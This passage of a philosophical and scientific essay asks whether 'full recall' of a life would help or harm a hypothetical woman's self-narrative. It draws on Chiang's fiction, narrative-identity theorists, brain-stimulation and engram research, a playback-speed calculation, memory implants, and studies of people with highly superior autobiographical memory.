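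Ted Chiang's short story "The Truth of Fact, the Truth of Feeling" (2013) describes a case of this kind. Its characters record their whole lives on video, and a new product called Remem selects the relevant clip whenever they refer to a past event. The narrator, a journalist, distrusts Remem. He remembers a quarrel in which his teenage daughter shouted that he was the reason her mother had left, and he regards it as the low point after which he worked to become a better father. The recording shows that he shouted the accusation at her. When he goes to apologise, he finds that she has always known this and sees their reconciliation rather differently. He comes to think that the best use of such a record is to admit that one was wrong.

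Chiang does not always treat the accurate version as better. A second plot follows Jijingi, a young man of the Tiv people in West Africa under colonial rule, who learns to write. The Tiv in the story have one word for what is right and another for what is precise. When a written European record contradicts the elders about how the clans are related, Jijingi first trusts the record, but he later accepts the elders' answer because it is right for the community. The father's false memory, by contrast, had mainly served himself and had harmed his daughter.

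This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often records would correct people or how well people would accept being corrected. It does show that leaving things out can protect a bad life story as well as a good one, which the argument from forgetting doesn't account for.

Schechtman's 2024 account helps explain why a correction can hurt so much. She argues that people "borrow" feeling from their past and future by identifying strongly with the person they were or will be, so that this person's fortunes affect how things are for them now. She compares anticipating a holiday to taking a loan against next week's pay, and recalling past happiness to drawing on savings. One of her examples is a mediocre used-car salesman who once won his town its first championship. When his manager scolds him, he can remember that he is also the hometown hero. It doesn't matter if he misremembers the team's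 shirts, but he may be crushed to find out that his part in the win was trivial.

For forty years Gillian has relied on two things of this kind: her pride in having stayed for her father, and the thought that she could have been a musician. The second resembles Schechtman's example of the boxer in *On the Waterfront* who says he could have been a contender. Such a thought has force only if the chance was real. Suppose full recall shows that she played very well at 19 and turned the college down out of fear. She would lose some of her pride and have better grounds than ever for regretting that she didn't become a musician. If it shows instead that her playing was never good enough, that regret would lose its basis.

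In either case, she can still identify with the girl who wrote the letter. Schechtman holds that we identify with a past person, and that we can do so while being wrong about what that person did. If Gillian is now ashamed of the letter, the shame connects her to that girl as closely as the pride did. Schechtman thinks her account also covers painful memories, though she argues the case mainly for pleasant ones. Gillian's numerical identity with the girl does not depend on this feeling of identification either. Schechtman says that identification alone cannot settle that question, and that in practice we settle who did what by following the same living human being.

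Whether the correction improves Gillian's identity depends partly on how much of her story it changes. Schechtman insists in her interview that a self-narrative must fit the basic facts, so by her standard a true correction improves Gillian's. It may also change less than Gillian fears at first. She wrote the letter before anyone knew that her father was ill, but he did then fall ill, and if she spent the next years looking after him, that part of the story is still true. A correction can also show someone in a better light, since, as Strawson points out, some people revise their past to their own disadvantage. Gillian may find out that she wasn't short with Keith on his last visit, after believing for 36 years that she was.

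All this assumes that full recall is accurate. If the procedure works like ordinary remembering, it has to fill gaps, and her self-image is one likely source. Reliving the afternoon could then give her vivid new evidence for the story it was supposed to check. A dated letter from the college would be a better test than repeated reliving.

She might also accept the correction without it becoming part of her story. Harrelson separates knowing one's past from identifying with it, and gives the example of a reformed criminal who can confess to old crimes with considerable detachment. Gillian could come to know that she was afraid as a historian knows such things about a stranger. She would gain knowledge, but her narrative identity might hardly change. A single correction, with months to absorb it, would probably do her more good than harm. That is less certain for several hundred in one afternoon,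 when the next would arrive before she had made sense of the last. Greater accuracy would not by itself make the corrected story more authentic.

### People who say they have no story

The argument so far rests on the assumption that Gillian lives by a story. Strawson denies that everyone does or should. He calls people "Diachronic" if they naturally experience the self they are now as something that existed in the further past and will exist in the further future. "Episodic" people have little or no such sense, though they know they are the same human being as before. He counts himself among them. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up to meet him, but doesn't feel that this happened to the self he now experiences himself to be. He says he has "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative".

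This isn't a result of poor memory. Strawson's example is the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory yet wrote of a persistent sensation that he was just beginning. If Gillian were like this, full recall could give her sixty years of vivid episodes, but she would have no life story for it to damage or correct. She might also see little point in it. Strawson compares the past to a musician's practice, which shapes how the musician plays whether or not she remembers the sessions.

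He also cites research on how each conscious recall alters a memory, and infers that the more people recall and retell their lives, the further they are likely to move from an accurate understanding of themselves. By this reasoning, spending an afternoon recalling everything would be a very bad idea. Harrelson accepts that retelling revises memories but denies that it must make a person's sense of self less accurate. It would if the original experience were the standard of truth, but people often understand events poorly while they are happening. At 19, for example, Gillian may not have recognised that she was afraid.

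Narrativists have answered Strawson in two incompatible ways. Schechtman accepted his report and revised her theory to accommodate it. She now says that a self-narrative is mostly implicit. When she answers an interviewer, she understands herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career without having to tell herself a story. She also holds that people need narrative abilities to be fully responsible agents, which is a matter of degree, but not to be persons in the most basic sense. So an afternoon that wrecked Gillian's story might make her a less capable agent for a while, but she would still be a person.

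Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, argues that philosophers should never have accepted the report, because it is one man's description of his inner life, supported by his reading of authors who are mostly dead. Taylor points to people who lose the sense that their lives form a connected story, such as soldiers with acute trauma and patients with borderline personality disorder. They suffer from this loss and find it hard to act or plan. He concedes that these cases are not conclusive. One limitation is that therapists and psychiatrists see people who are in difficulty, so these cases can't show how someone who has never felt a need for a story manages.

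Strawson isn't entirely alone. In *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen writes that he has no trouble identifying with the idea of an Episodic person, and Harrelson says that psychologists have since confirmed that some people look back on their past with detachment. That is a weaker claim than saying they have no life story, and it doesn't establish how many such people there are. Lukić (2024) concludes that a narrative self is necessary in all but a very small number of cases. Even a few exceptions would make the first step of the argument from forgetting false as a claim about everyone.

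If, as Schechtman concedes, a life story can be so implicit that its owner never tells it or takes any interest in it, then far more people have one, but it is hard to see how full recall could destroy it. A background sense of being a retired surveyor with a grown-up daughter does not depend on having forgotten thousands of lunches. Full recall could more easily disrupt the explicit stories that people tell others and use to explain themselves.

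The dispute is also ethical. Strawson thinks that looking for a story in one's life usually does more harm than good. Kauppinen argues, by contrast, in *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives* that a life is better for the person living it if its parts connect as they do in a good story, though he agrees that the best lives don't revolve around a single project. On his view, Gillian may gain something from the truth about the letter if she can still connect it to what came later, for instance by taking up the piano again at 60.

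Gillian does not seem to be Episodic. She has used the letter to explain herself for forty years, while a person of Strawson's temperament would probably have stopped mentioning it by thirty. She therefore has more to lose from the afternoon than he would, but it could also put more right for her.

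## Laboratory evidence on whether a life is stored and how fast it could be recalled

Gillian can find out about the letter from her own memory only if her brain still stores something from that week. For decades, the best-known reason to think it does came from operations on people with epilepsy.

### Penfield's electrode

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, kept his patients awake under local anaesthetic while he applied a weak current to the exposed surface of the brain. The brain has no pain receptors, and the patients' reports helped him spare working tissue. In 1934 he stimulated the right temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, J. V., who cried out that a crowd of people was yelling at her for doing something wrong. When asked, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, considers this the first of Penfield's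 "experiential phenomena", in which the current makes a conscious patient aware of an earlier experience.

Later cases were more vivid. A young man who had recently arrived from South Africa experienced laughing with his cousins on a farm there, while fully aware that he was in an operating room in Montreal. Such scenes stopped as soon as Penfield switched off the current and repeated when he switched it on again, according to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation. Penfield compared them to a strip of film with a soundtrack, and in 1955 he argued that the brain keeps a permanent record of the stream of consciousness. If he was right, Gillian's brain holds a record of her week, and the procedure only has to find it.

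Penfield's group explored the temporal lobes of 520 people, and 40 of them, or about 8%, had these experiences, according to Slovaronline's *Cortical probing and hallucinations* and The Skeptic's Dictionary. The low rate doesn't refute Penfield, since an electrode touches only a few points on a large surface. The weaker part of his case was inferring a complete record from those 40 people.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser criticized that inference in 1967. Penfield had assumed that the scenes were memories because they felt familiar, that they were accurate because they were vivid, and that the record was complete because it included trivial events. Neisser replied that things often feel familiar when they aren't, that the images some people see while falling asleep are just as vivid, and that remembering some trivial events doesn't prove that a person remembers all of them. He thought the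 scenes resembled dreams, which the brain puts together from many sources.

Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus renewed the criticism in a 1980 article on whether stored information is permanent. Nobody had confirmed that any of the scenes had happened as the patients described them, and some could hardly have been replays. Psych Web's *Brain Stimulation* mentions a woman who watched herself giving birth from above, and a patient who heard both sides of a private telephone conversation from across the room. The Loftuses also cited experiments in which a misleading question about something people had seen seemed to replace the original detail, and even offering money did not bring it back. Other psychologists later disputed whether the detail had really gone. A failure to remember cannot settle that, because a defender of permanence can always say that the right cue has not yet been found. The claim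 that the brain keeps everything is therefore very hard to disprove, which is a good reason to ask for positive evidence.

Penfield himself partly withdrew his claim. He noticed that his patients never reported eating, sex, pain, weeping or carrying out a skilled task, though a complete record would include them. He accepted that dreams and earlier acts of remembering could alter a memory, so a revived experience could hardly be an exact copy. He also gave up the idea that the record lay in the part of the brain he had been stimulating, and finally guessed that it was in the upper brainstem. But he still believed that the scenes came from stored impressions.

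### What later stimulation studies found

About 112 patients in the published literature have had memories during brain stimulation. Jonathan Curot and colleagues reviewed eighty years of such reports in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (2017) and added cases of their own. Most of the memories had little detail, and only a few were episodic. Only stimulation of the hippocampus produced episodic memories, while stimulation of the neighbouring rhinal cortex mostly brought up facts about the patient's own life. Curot and colleagues concluded that these results do not support the idea of a highly stable and detailed memory.

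Surgeons still stimulate the brain during operations on awake patients, but Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, know of no surgical publication since Penfield's that describes memories induced this way. They suspect this is mainly because the anaesthetics and the current have changed and surgeons have less time to question patients. Sjöberg gives more weight to suggestion. A surgeon interested in memories will ask about them, and a patient who hears an indistinct noise may decide, when a famous brain expert asks her, that she is remembering her family.

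The highest rate so far comes from a study designed to examine stimulation and memory. Doctors stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, in 42 people with Alzheimer's disease, and 20 of them had flashbacks. At 7 volts, one patient vaguely recalled helping someone find something on his property. At 10 volts, the patient remembered that it was night and around Halloween. The stronger current may have brought a memory into focus, or it might equally have produced more material for the patient to interpret. Flashbacks were rare per attempt. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* reports 66 from 2,054 combinations of site and setting in 39 patients, or about 3%.

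Sjöberg's best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer. In 1982, Itzhak Fried and colleagues showed patients faces or slanted lines, distracted them, and then asked them to pick out what they had seen. Applying current to the upper temporal lobe, one of the areas where Penfield had found his scenes, while patients chose made them more likely to "remember" faces and lines they had not seen. In a randomised trial, fornix stimulation did not reliably improve memory in people with Alzheimer's disease. Sjöberg argues that false memories explain the pattern at least as well as improved retrieval does, but doesn't claim to have proved that the scenes are false.

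One case counts somewhat against him. Jacobs, Lega and Anderson (2012), in *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories*, studied a man in his thirties who began to think about his high school whenever they stimulated one site in his left temporal lobe. This happened twice in one session and twice more two weeks later. With the current off, they asked him 32 questions ten times each, some about his school and some about other things. Only the electrode at that site recorded a distinct response to the school questions, a smaller rise in activity than the other questions caused. This type of stimulation temporarily quietens nearby cells, so it may have imitated the state his brain normally enters when he thinks about school.

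So a current can probably reach the networks people use for real remembering. In this man, it brought to mind a topic ("stuff from, like, high school"), and nobody checked his memories against what had happened there. A similar electrode might make Gillian think of the year she was 19 without helping her remember why she wrote the letter.

### Lost memories that came back in mice

Experiments on mice provide better evidence that a brain can store memories its owner cannot recall. Researchers can engineer a mouse so that the cells active during an experience become sensitive to light, then make those cells fire weeks later by shining light on them. Neuroscientists call such a group of cells an engram, the physical trace of a memory.

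Young mice, like young children, forget quickly. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power and colleagues (2023) gave 17-day-old mice electric shocks in a box and labelled the cells that were active in part of the hippocampus. When the mice were adults, at 63 days, the researchers put them in a different box for twelve minutes and switched a blue light on and off every three minutes to activate the labelled cells. The mice froze, a sign of fear, much more while the light was on. Mice that had been in the first box without being shocked did not freeze more, although they had as many labelled cells, so the light itself did not cause the fear. Guskjolen and colleagues had also recovered a forgotten infant fear in this way in an earlier experiment, which *Episodic memory development* reviews.

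Strong reminders can also revive infant memories in rodents without the use of light, as *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* notes. Memories formed after infancy can be recovered too. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, researchers restored mice's recognition of other mice after sleep deprivation had disrupted it. *Optogenetics*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, describes a similar recovery in mice with an early form of the illness. These findings show that at least some forgetting is a failure of retrieval.

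The experiment does not show how much forgetting is of this kind. The experimenters marked the cells active during one frightening event and returned to them about six weeks later, so they learned nothing about the thousands of more ordinary moments they did not mark. Freezing shows only that the mouse is afraid, not that it remembers the colour of the box or what came before the shock. Infant memories in mice are also less precise than adult ones. Nobody labelled Gillian's cells in 1966, so a procedure would have to work out which of them belonged to which day, after six decades of later learning had changed many of the same networks.

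The evidence in people so far concerns encoding. In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned awake infants while they looked at photographs. They later showed each infant an old photograph beside a new one. A baby who looks longer at the old one has presumably recognised it. From about the age of one, the hippocampus had been more active when infants first saw the photographs they later seemed to remember. The effect appeared in 11 of the 13 infants over a year old but not in the younger ones, according to ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Confirm Babies Form Memories, Challenging Long-Held Beliefs*.

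This makes it less likely that Gillian's early years are blank because her brain could not record them. But the infants had to remember a photograph only until later in the session, while an adult's memories of infancy would have to last for decades. Nick Turk-Browne, who worked on the study, regards the rodent experiments as the best evidence that infant memories persist, but he told Scientific American that nobody can do the same test in humans (*We Make Memories as Babies—So Why Do We Forget Them?*, 2025). So much of Gillian's memory of infancy may survive, or nearly all of it may be gone.

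### How fast a brain goes over the past

Even if a whole life were still stored in memory, a person would have to recall it all in an afternoon. Brains do sometimes replay past events faster than they happened.

As a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire in sequence, each at a particular place on the track. When the rat later sleeps, some of these cells fire again in the same order, which neuroscientists call replay. Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson reported in 2002 that replay came in bursts of about a tenth of a second, each repeating the sequence about twenty times faster than it had occurred during the run.

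Something similar occurs in people. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reported in 2016 that volunteers' brains ran through patterns for about four objects in roughly 120 milliseconds while the volunteers worked on a problem about paths through six familiar objects. Each pattern represented a single picture, and neither experiment suggests that the rat or the volunteers relived anything.

Conscious recall is much slower. In a study published in 2017, Janice Chen and colleagues had people watch about fifty minutes of a television drama and then describe it aloud in as much detail as they could. The descriptions took 22 minutes on average, a little less than half the viewing time. Silent recall can be quicker because people don't have to find words, but they still save time mainly by skipping. In experiments with wearable cameras, Olivier Jeunehomme, Arnaud D'Argembeau and colleagues found that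 people remember an outing as a series of separate moments with gaps between them, and that the gaps are larger for walking from place to place than for doing something.

This difference is crucial for full recall. Remembering an event can take less time than the event itself because the memory is replayed faster or because most of it is left out. People leave out a good deal when they remember, but full recall would have to include almost everything.

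### The playback calculation

The forty years from Gillian's twentieth birthday to her sixtieth, a period that excludes the letter, contain 40 × 365 × 16 = 233,600 waking hours, assuming 16 a day. Playing them back at normal speed without a break would take 26.7 years. Fitting them into 24 hours would require playback at about 9,700 times normal speed.

| Speed of playback | Time needed for forty years of waking life |
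|---|---|
| Normal speed | 26.7 years |
| Describing a television drama aloud (about 2.3 times) | about 12 years |
| Replay in a sleeping rat (about 20 times) | about 16 months |
| Speed needed to finish in one day (about 9,700 times) | 1 day |

Even at the rat's speed, with no sleep and no skipping, Gillian would be in the chair for well over a year. Her actual offer, sixty years in a five-hour afternoon, would require a speed-up of about 70,000 times.

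At 9,700 times normal speed, each waking day would last six seconds, and a two-hour visit from Keith would last three quarters of a second. A word that took a third of a second to say would last about 34 millionths of a second, but a single electrical impulse in a nerve cell lasts about a thousandth of a second, some thirty times longer. Her neurons therefore could not repeat the original pattern of activity at that speed, however well the machine triggered it.

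Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", published at the end of 2024, that people handle about 10 bits of information a second in tasks such as typing, solving puzzles and memorising cards. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, so nearly all of that information has no effect on what a person does or decides.

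At 10 bits a second, Gillian could take in 864,000 bits during 24 hours in the chair, or about 59 bits for each of the 14,600 days in those forty years. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so she could take in about ten words about each day, such as "Rain. Surveyed the quay. Argued with my daughter about shoes."

Zheng and Meister based their figure of 10 bits on performance, so it will seem much too low to anyone who thinks experience is far richer than what people can report or act on. A higher figure would make little difference to the comparison. If Gillian took in a thousand times more, both in ordinary life and during the replay, each day could hold a thousand times more, but there would also be a thousand times more to fit into it. The mismatch of 9,700 to one would disappear only if she could take in her past thousands of times faster than she took in the present.

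### What a rapid recall could be

Perhaps "rapid" recall would be recall of a summary. At ten words a day for forty years, the summary would be a book of nearly 150,000 words, which might teach Gillian a great deal about herself. But reading it, or suddenly knowing its contents, would add only to her factual memory.

A sample would let her relive moments at normal speed but would leave out most of her life. Five hours would give her 25 seconds from every month since her birth. Whoever chose the seconds would have a great deal of power over the resulting story, and a machine that picked them at random would probably miss the letter. This would be selective recall, even if she came away convinced that she had seen everything.

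Some people who have come close to death say that they saw their whole lives at once. If thousands of memories could come back in parallel, the playback calculation would not apply. The brain does process many things in parallel, such as the parts of a scene. But different memories share many of the same cells, so activating thousands at once might well blend them until none was distinct. People also seem able to follow only about one train of thought at a time. Gillian might feel strongly that her entire past was present and still have to think about the letter in particular before she learned anything from it.

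The remaining possibility is to change the brain. A procedure might alter the connections in Gillian's brain in an afternoon and leave her with total access to her memories, without her having to relive anything during the procedure. Or it might replace her neurons with something thousands of times faster. She could then relive every waking hour of her first sixty years between lunch and supper. Her daughter would expect a woman who had been away for an afternoon, but to Gillian it would feel like forty years. No laboratory is close to either procedure.

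### What memory implants have done so far

Existing implants have the much smaller aim of helping people remember what they are learning now. Stimulation has had mixed results. In the studies tabulated in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation*, stimulating the hippocampus often worsened memory for words, objects and faces, while several small studies of the fornix found improvements. Kucewicz et al. (2023) write that researchers have not yet worked out the best method or how stimulating one area improves memory.

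Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and his colleagues tried to make the current resemble a patient's own signals. In a 2018 study, they recorded from the hippocampus of a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers modeled mathematically how cells in one part of the hippocampus drive cells in the next when a patient successfully stores an image. They then delivered the pattern the model predicted while the patient looked at new images. Performance improved by 37% on this task and by 35% in a recognition test after a longer delay.

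Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania studies when to stimulate the brain. Their recordings suggested that brain activity can predict whether someone will remember an item. In *Direct brain stimulation modulates encoding states and memory performance in humans* (2017), they found that stimulation helped when memory was working badly and did harm when it was working well. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) therefore had a computer monitor 25 epilepsy patients as they studied lists of twelve words, and stimulate only when it predicted that they would forget. With electrodes in the side of the temporal lobe, patients recalled about 15% more words, equivalent to remembering 4.6 words from a list instead of four.

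The group later reported a gain of 19% in eight people with moderate or severe brain injuries, the intended users. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave an implant based on this work its "breakthrough" designation (Penn Today, *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory*, 2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review of a promising device but does not approve it for sale.

A gain of this size could be well worth having for someone who can no longer keep track of a conversation, but it is far short of recalling a life. The patients were remembering words and pictures they had seen minutes or at most hours earlier, and the researchers could check their answers against a list. Both devices also work by improving encoding. One of them might help Gillian remember what her daughter tells her tomorrow, but it could not change how she encoded the letter 41 years ago. To recall the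 letter, she would need help with retrieval, and Fried's patients picked out faces they had never seen when the current was on during retrieval.

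## People who remember almost every day, and people who remember almost none

A few people already have something close to total access to their past, though no procedure can provide it. In 2000 a 34-year-old woman wrote to James McGaugh, who studies memory at the University of California, Irvine, because she could not stop remembering. Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and McGaugh tested her over several years and described her in 2006 under the initials AJ. She has since made her name, Jill Price, public. When they gave her a date, she told them what day of the week it had been and what she had done. They once asked her, without warning, to write down the date of every Easter since 1980. In ten minutes she wrote down 24 dates, one of which was wrong by two days, and added what she had been doing each time.

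AJ was the first modern case of HSAM. Researchers have since identified almost a hundred more, according to a review of 20 studies, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024).

### What the tests select for

Most of these people qualified by passing two quizzes. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012) gave the quizzes by telephone in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*. The Public Events Quiz has 30 questions. Half name an event, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and ask for its date. The other half give a date and ask what happened. Every question also asks for the day of the week. Anyone who scores at least 50% goes on to the 10 Dates Quiz, also called the Random Dates Quiz, for which a computer picks ten dates since the person was fifteen. For each date, the person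 earns one point for the day of the week, one for a verifiable public event within a month of the date, and one for something from their own life. The pass mark is 65%.

The quiz awards the third point for any personal event the person offers, whether or not anyone can confirm it. So the quizzes mainly measure how well people can date the past. Someone who could relive her whole childhood but never knew the dates would fail, and Gillian might have total access to her past and fail too.

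LePort and colleagues also checked personal memories by asking people who had passed both quizzes about five occasions, such as their eighteenth birthday and first day at university, and comparing the answers with transcripts, photographs and diaries. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) put the accuracy of verifiable details at 97% in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*.

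Almost everyone in these studies came forward because they, or someone close to them, thought their memory was unusual. In the 2012 study, 115 people who claimed to have HSAM took the first quiz, 41 qualified for the second, and 31 of the 36 who took it passed. UC Irvine reported 33 confirmed cases at the time, among more than 500 people assessed. Craig Stark, one of the researchers, described the people he had studied as highly functional and successful, but he told Gizmodo that people who cope less well may never get in touch. Someone who had never found her memory remarkable might not get in touch either. So we can't tell from these samples how common HSAM is, or what proportion of people with it are unhappy about it.

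### They forget too, but more slowly

In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) interviewed 30 people with HSAM and 20 controls by telephone. Each person described every day of the past week, then the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier, with two minutes for each date. A month later, the researchers rang without warning and asked about the first week again. They counted the details specific to each day. "I took my brother to the dentist in the morning", for example, contains three.

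The table gives the midpoints of their estimates.

| Time since the day described | Extra details per day from people with HSAM |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1 or 2, which could be chance |
| One month | about 18 |
| One year | about 17 |
| Ten years | about 14 |

People with HSAM also forgot a good deal. A month later, they reported about 15 fewer details per day than in the first week. They don't remember every day either. BB, a young British man with HSAM, gave detailed memories for 88.4% of 500 dates.

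The two groups may have tied in the first week because of the two-minute limit, since almost everyone had more to say about recent days than they could fit. LePort and colleagues therefore retested five people from each group without a limit, and the groups again reported similar amounts, though five is too few to rule out a modest difference. The one-month figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers could not reach nine of the controls for the second call.

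LePort and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM take in about as much from a day as anyone else, but retain it far better. If Gillian's brain discarded most of its memories of the week of the letter within a month, acquiring HSAM at 60 would not bring them back.

However, people can report only what they can retrieve, so better retrieval could produce much the same table. According to the BIAL Foundation's *How does a brain that never forgets work?* (2026), an experiment that compared three people with HSAM to 16 others suggests that efficient access to memories matters as well as storage. If access accounts for much of the difference, people with ordinary memory may store more than they ever retrieve.

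Research on HSAM also gives some idea of how fast a very good memory works. When researchers gave BB dates he knew, he took just under two seconds to find a memory and about twelve to fill in the details. At twelve seconds for each day of her life, Gillian would need 73 hours to go through all 21,900 days, and she would get only a glimpse of each.

### Accurate memories and false ones

Patihis and colleagues tested whether highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) protects people from remembering things that never happened. They gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls several tasks that reliably produce false memories.

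In one task, participants saw lists of related words and later had to pick out the words they had seen. Each list left out a closely related word, such as "sleep" from a list containing "bed", "rest" and "tired". Both groups wrongly accepted about 14 of the 20 missing words. In another task, they looked at photographs of two thefts and later read descriptions containing six false details. People with HSAM afterwards chose an average of 2.65 of the false details, against 1.92 for the controls. But when the researchers asked where each detail had come from, the two groups were equally likely to say they had seen it in the photographs.

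The researchers also asked about footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No such footage exists, but 20% of the people with HSAM and 29% of the controls indicated on a questionnaire that they had seen it. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much. Every person with HSAM made at least one kind of error.

These tasks used words, photographs and news, whereas people with HSAM excel at remembering their own lives. They may well be more resistant to error there, and the 97% figure suggests that they are usually right. But researchers can verify only details such as the weather, the date and who was present. Gillian most wants to know whether she was afraid when she wrote the letter. The review by Talbot and colleagues mentions studies in which people with HSAM were no better than controls at remembering how they had felt about an election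 three weeks or six months afterwards. An election isn't a decision about one's future, but the result gives some reason to doubt that even an exceptional memory for events would answer her question.

### Why some people find it a burden

AJ called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". She had been through periods of depression, took medication for anxiety and had several phobias. But she told McGaugh that she would not choose to have lived without it, even though it was a burden.

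Many people with HSAM have obsessive habits, such as hoarding or avoiding germs. In 2016, LePort and colleagues had 32 people with HSAM complete the Leyton Obsessional Inventory, a survey of obsessive habits and thoughts. Their average score was 31.75. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) averaged 33.3 in a 1970 study, and Talbot and colleagues' review describes the two scores as indistinguishable.

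That comparison makes people with HSAM look more like patients than they probably are. The older figure comes from only 17 patients, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The healthy people in 1970 averaged about 10, but LePort and colleagues' own controls averaged 23.22, perhaps partly because they answered online instead of in an interview. People with HSAM still scored about eight points higher than these controls, compared with more than twenty points higher than the healthy people in 1970. Some people with HSAM have no symptoms, including BB and GC, an Italian man who passed the tests at 75 and again at 80.

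Obsessive habits might help to produce HSAM. Among 19 participants, those who scored higher for such habits were more consistent when asked about the same days again a month later. Some said that when they are stuck in traffic or trying to fall asleep, they go over what they did on that date in earlier years. This would amount to regular, if unintended, practice. The repetition that makes their memory so good could then also make it tiring. But the case of BB suggests that there is more than one way to have HSAM.

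TL, a 17-year-old French girl, seems to live quite comfortably with her memory. Paris Brain Institute's *Mental Time Travel* (2025) describes how she keeps her memories in an imagined "white room" with a very low ceiling, filed in binders by theme and date. She looks through the binders to find a memory of a holiday or a childhood toy. She keeps the memory of her grandfather's death in a chest. Next door, she has a room of pack ice where she calms down when she is angry, and another room for thinking about problems. A room full of soldiers appeared when her father left home to join the army. What she learned at school, which she calls her "black memory", is not in any of these rooms and carries no particular feeling for her.

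Perhaps, then, people with HSAM suffer when they cannot control what they recall, rather than because they recall so much. They all have far more memories than other people, yet AJ was exhausted and TL apparently is not, so the amount alone can't explain the difference.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) might control it through an unusual ability to suppress what is irrelevant. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, looked for this ability in DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist who says he can control his remembering. He and 20 matched men did six tasks. In one, they had to hold back the obvious ending to a sentence and give a word that made no sense, such as saying that hens produce bananas. In another, they saw the name of one colour printed in another and had to name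 the ink colour. DT did no better than the others. However, nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on some tasks, which would have hidden any special ability, and only one task involved memory directly.

Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, tested deliberate forgetting in 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls. Participants saw words one at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Five minutes later, recognition was lower for the words they had been told to forget than for those they had been told to remember, by 10 percentage points in the HSAM group and 12 in the control group. People with HSAM therefore seem able to forget a word on request about as well as other people. Their brains were more active than the controls' while they did so, which may mean it took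 more effort.

DT may not need any special power to suppress memories. Psychologists have suggested that a cue becomes less effective when too many memories share it. If Gillian had smelled turpentine only once, in her parents' shop, the smell might immediately remind her of that occasion. If she could remember five hundred occasions when she had smelled it, the smell might not bring any of them to mind. Having many memories would then partly protect people from being flooded by them.

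Two single-case studies that bear on this idea had conflicting results. *Frequency and characteristics of spontaneous memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a one-day diary study, found that DT had no more unbidden memories than matched controls, but his were more vivid and more about himself. Cleary, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, studied a woman who scored two standard deviations above average for how often she had such memories, higher than about 97 people in 100. They think these intrusions may be what strengthens her memory.

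The evidence slightly favours control over memories, rather than the number of memories, as an explanation of who suffers. TL and DT say that they are in control, but nobody has measured this in them and in AJ by the same method. AJ's anxiety and depression may have caused her lack of control, since both can make painful memories intrude on people whose memory is otherwise ordinary. TL is also only 17, and may have had less to regret. Separating these possibilities would take a study that records the unbidden memories and distress of many people with HSAM over several years.

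Total access is supposed to work at will, so AJ's experience shows what could happen to Gillian if that part of the procedure failed. She would be able to say what she did on any day in 1990, but memories of those days would also come to her when she didn't want them, even while she was eating breakfast.

### Shereshevsky and abstract thought

The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky also had trouble controlling what he recalled. He gave several performances in an evening, and tables of numbers from earlier ones would reappear in his mind. According to Alexander Luria, the psychologist who studied him for about thirty years, Shereshevsky tried writing the numbers down and burning the paper, but he still saw them on the charred remains. One evening he noticed that a table wasn't appearing, and realized this was because he didn't want it to. After that, he could keep the tables from coming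 back.

Writers who believe we need to forget in order to think often cite Shereshevsky, because he seems to be a real Funes. He could repeat lists of words more than a decade after hearing them. But he could memorise rows of digits such as 1234, 2345 and 3456 without noticing the pattern. Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues (2018), in *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited*, report that he could not understand poetry, metaphors or abstract ideas, and quote him as saying he could understand only what he could "visualize". Faces confused him because he saw them as changing patterns of light and shade.

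His case shows that a person can have an extraordinary memory and find abstraction very hard. It can't show that the memory caused the difficulty, because Shereshevsky was unusual in other ways that might explain both. He had synaesthesia, in which one sense sets off another, so sounds brought colours, tastes and textures with them, and the taste of food made it hard for him to follow what he was reading. Someone who gets a vivid picture from every word may struggle with a poem however good or bad his memory is. Fornazzari and colleagues suggest that he may also have been autistic. This is only a possibility, because they base the diagnosis on a book written about him decades ago and apply the same diagnosis to Funes, who is fictional.

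Shereshevsky is also a poor example of someone who remembers his whole life, because his gift was mainly for lists, tables and formulas. He claimed memories from the age of one, but Luria wrote that he lived his personal life "as in a haze".

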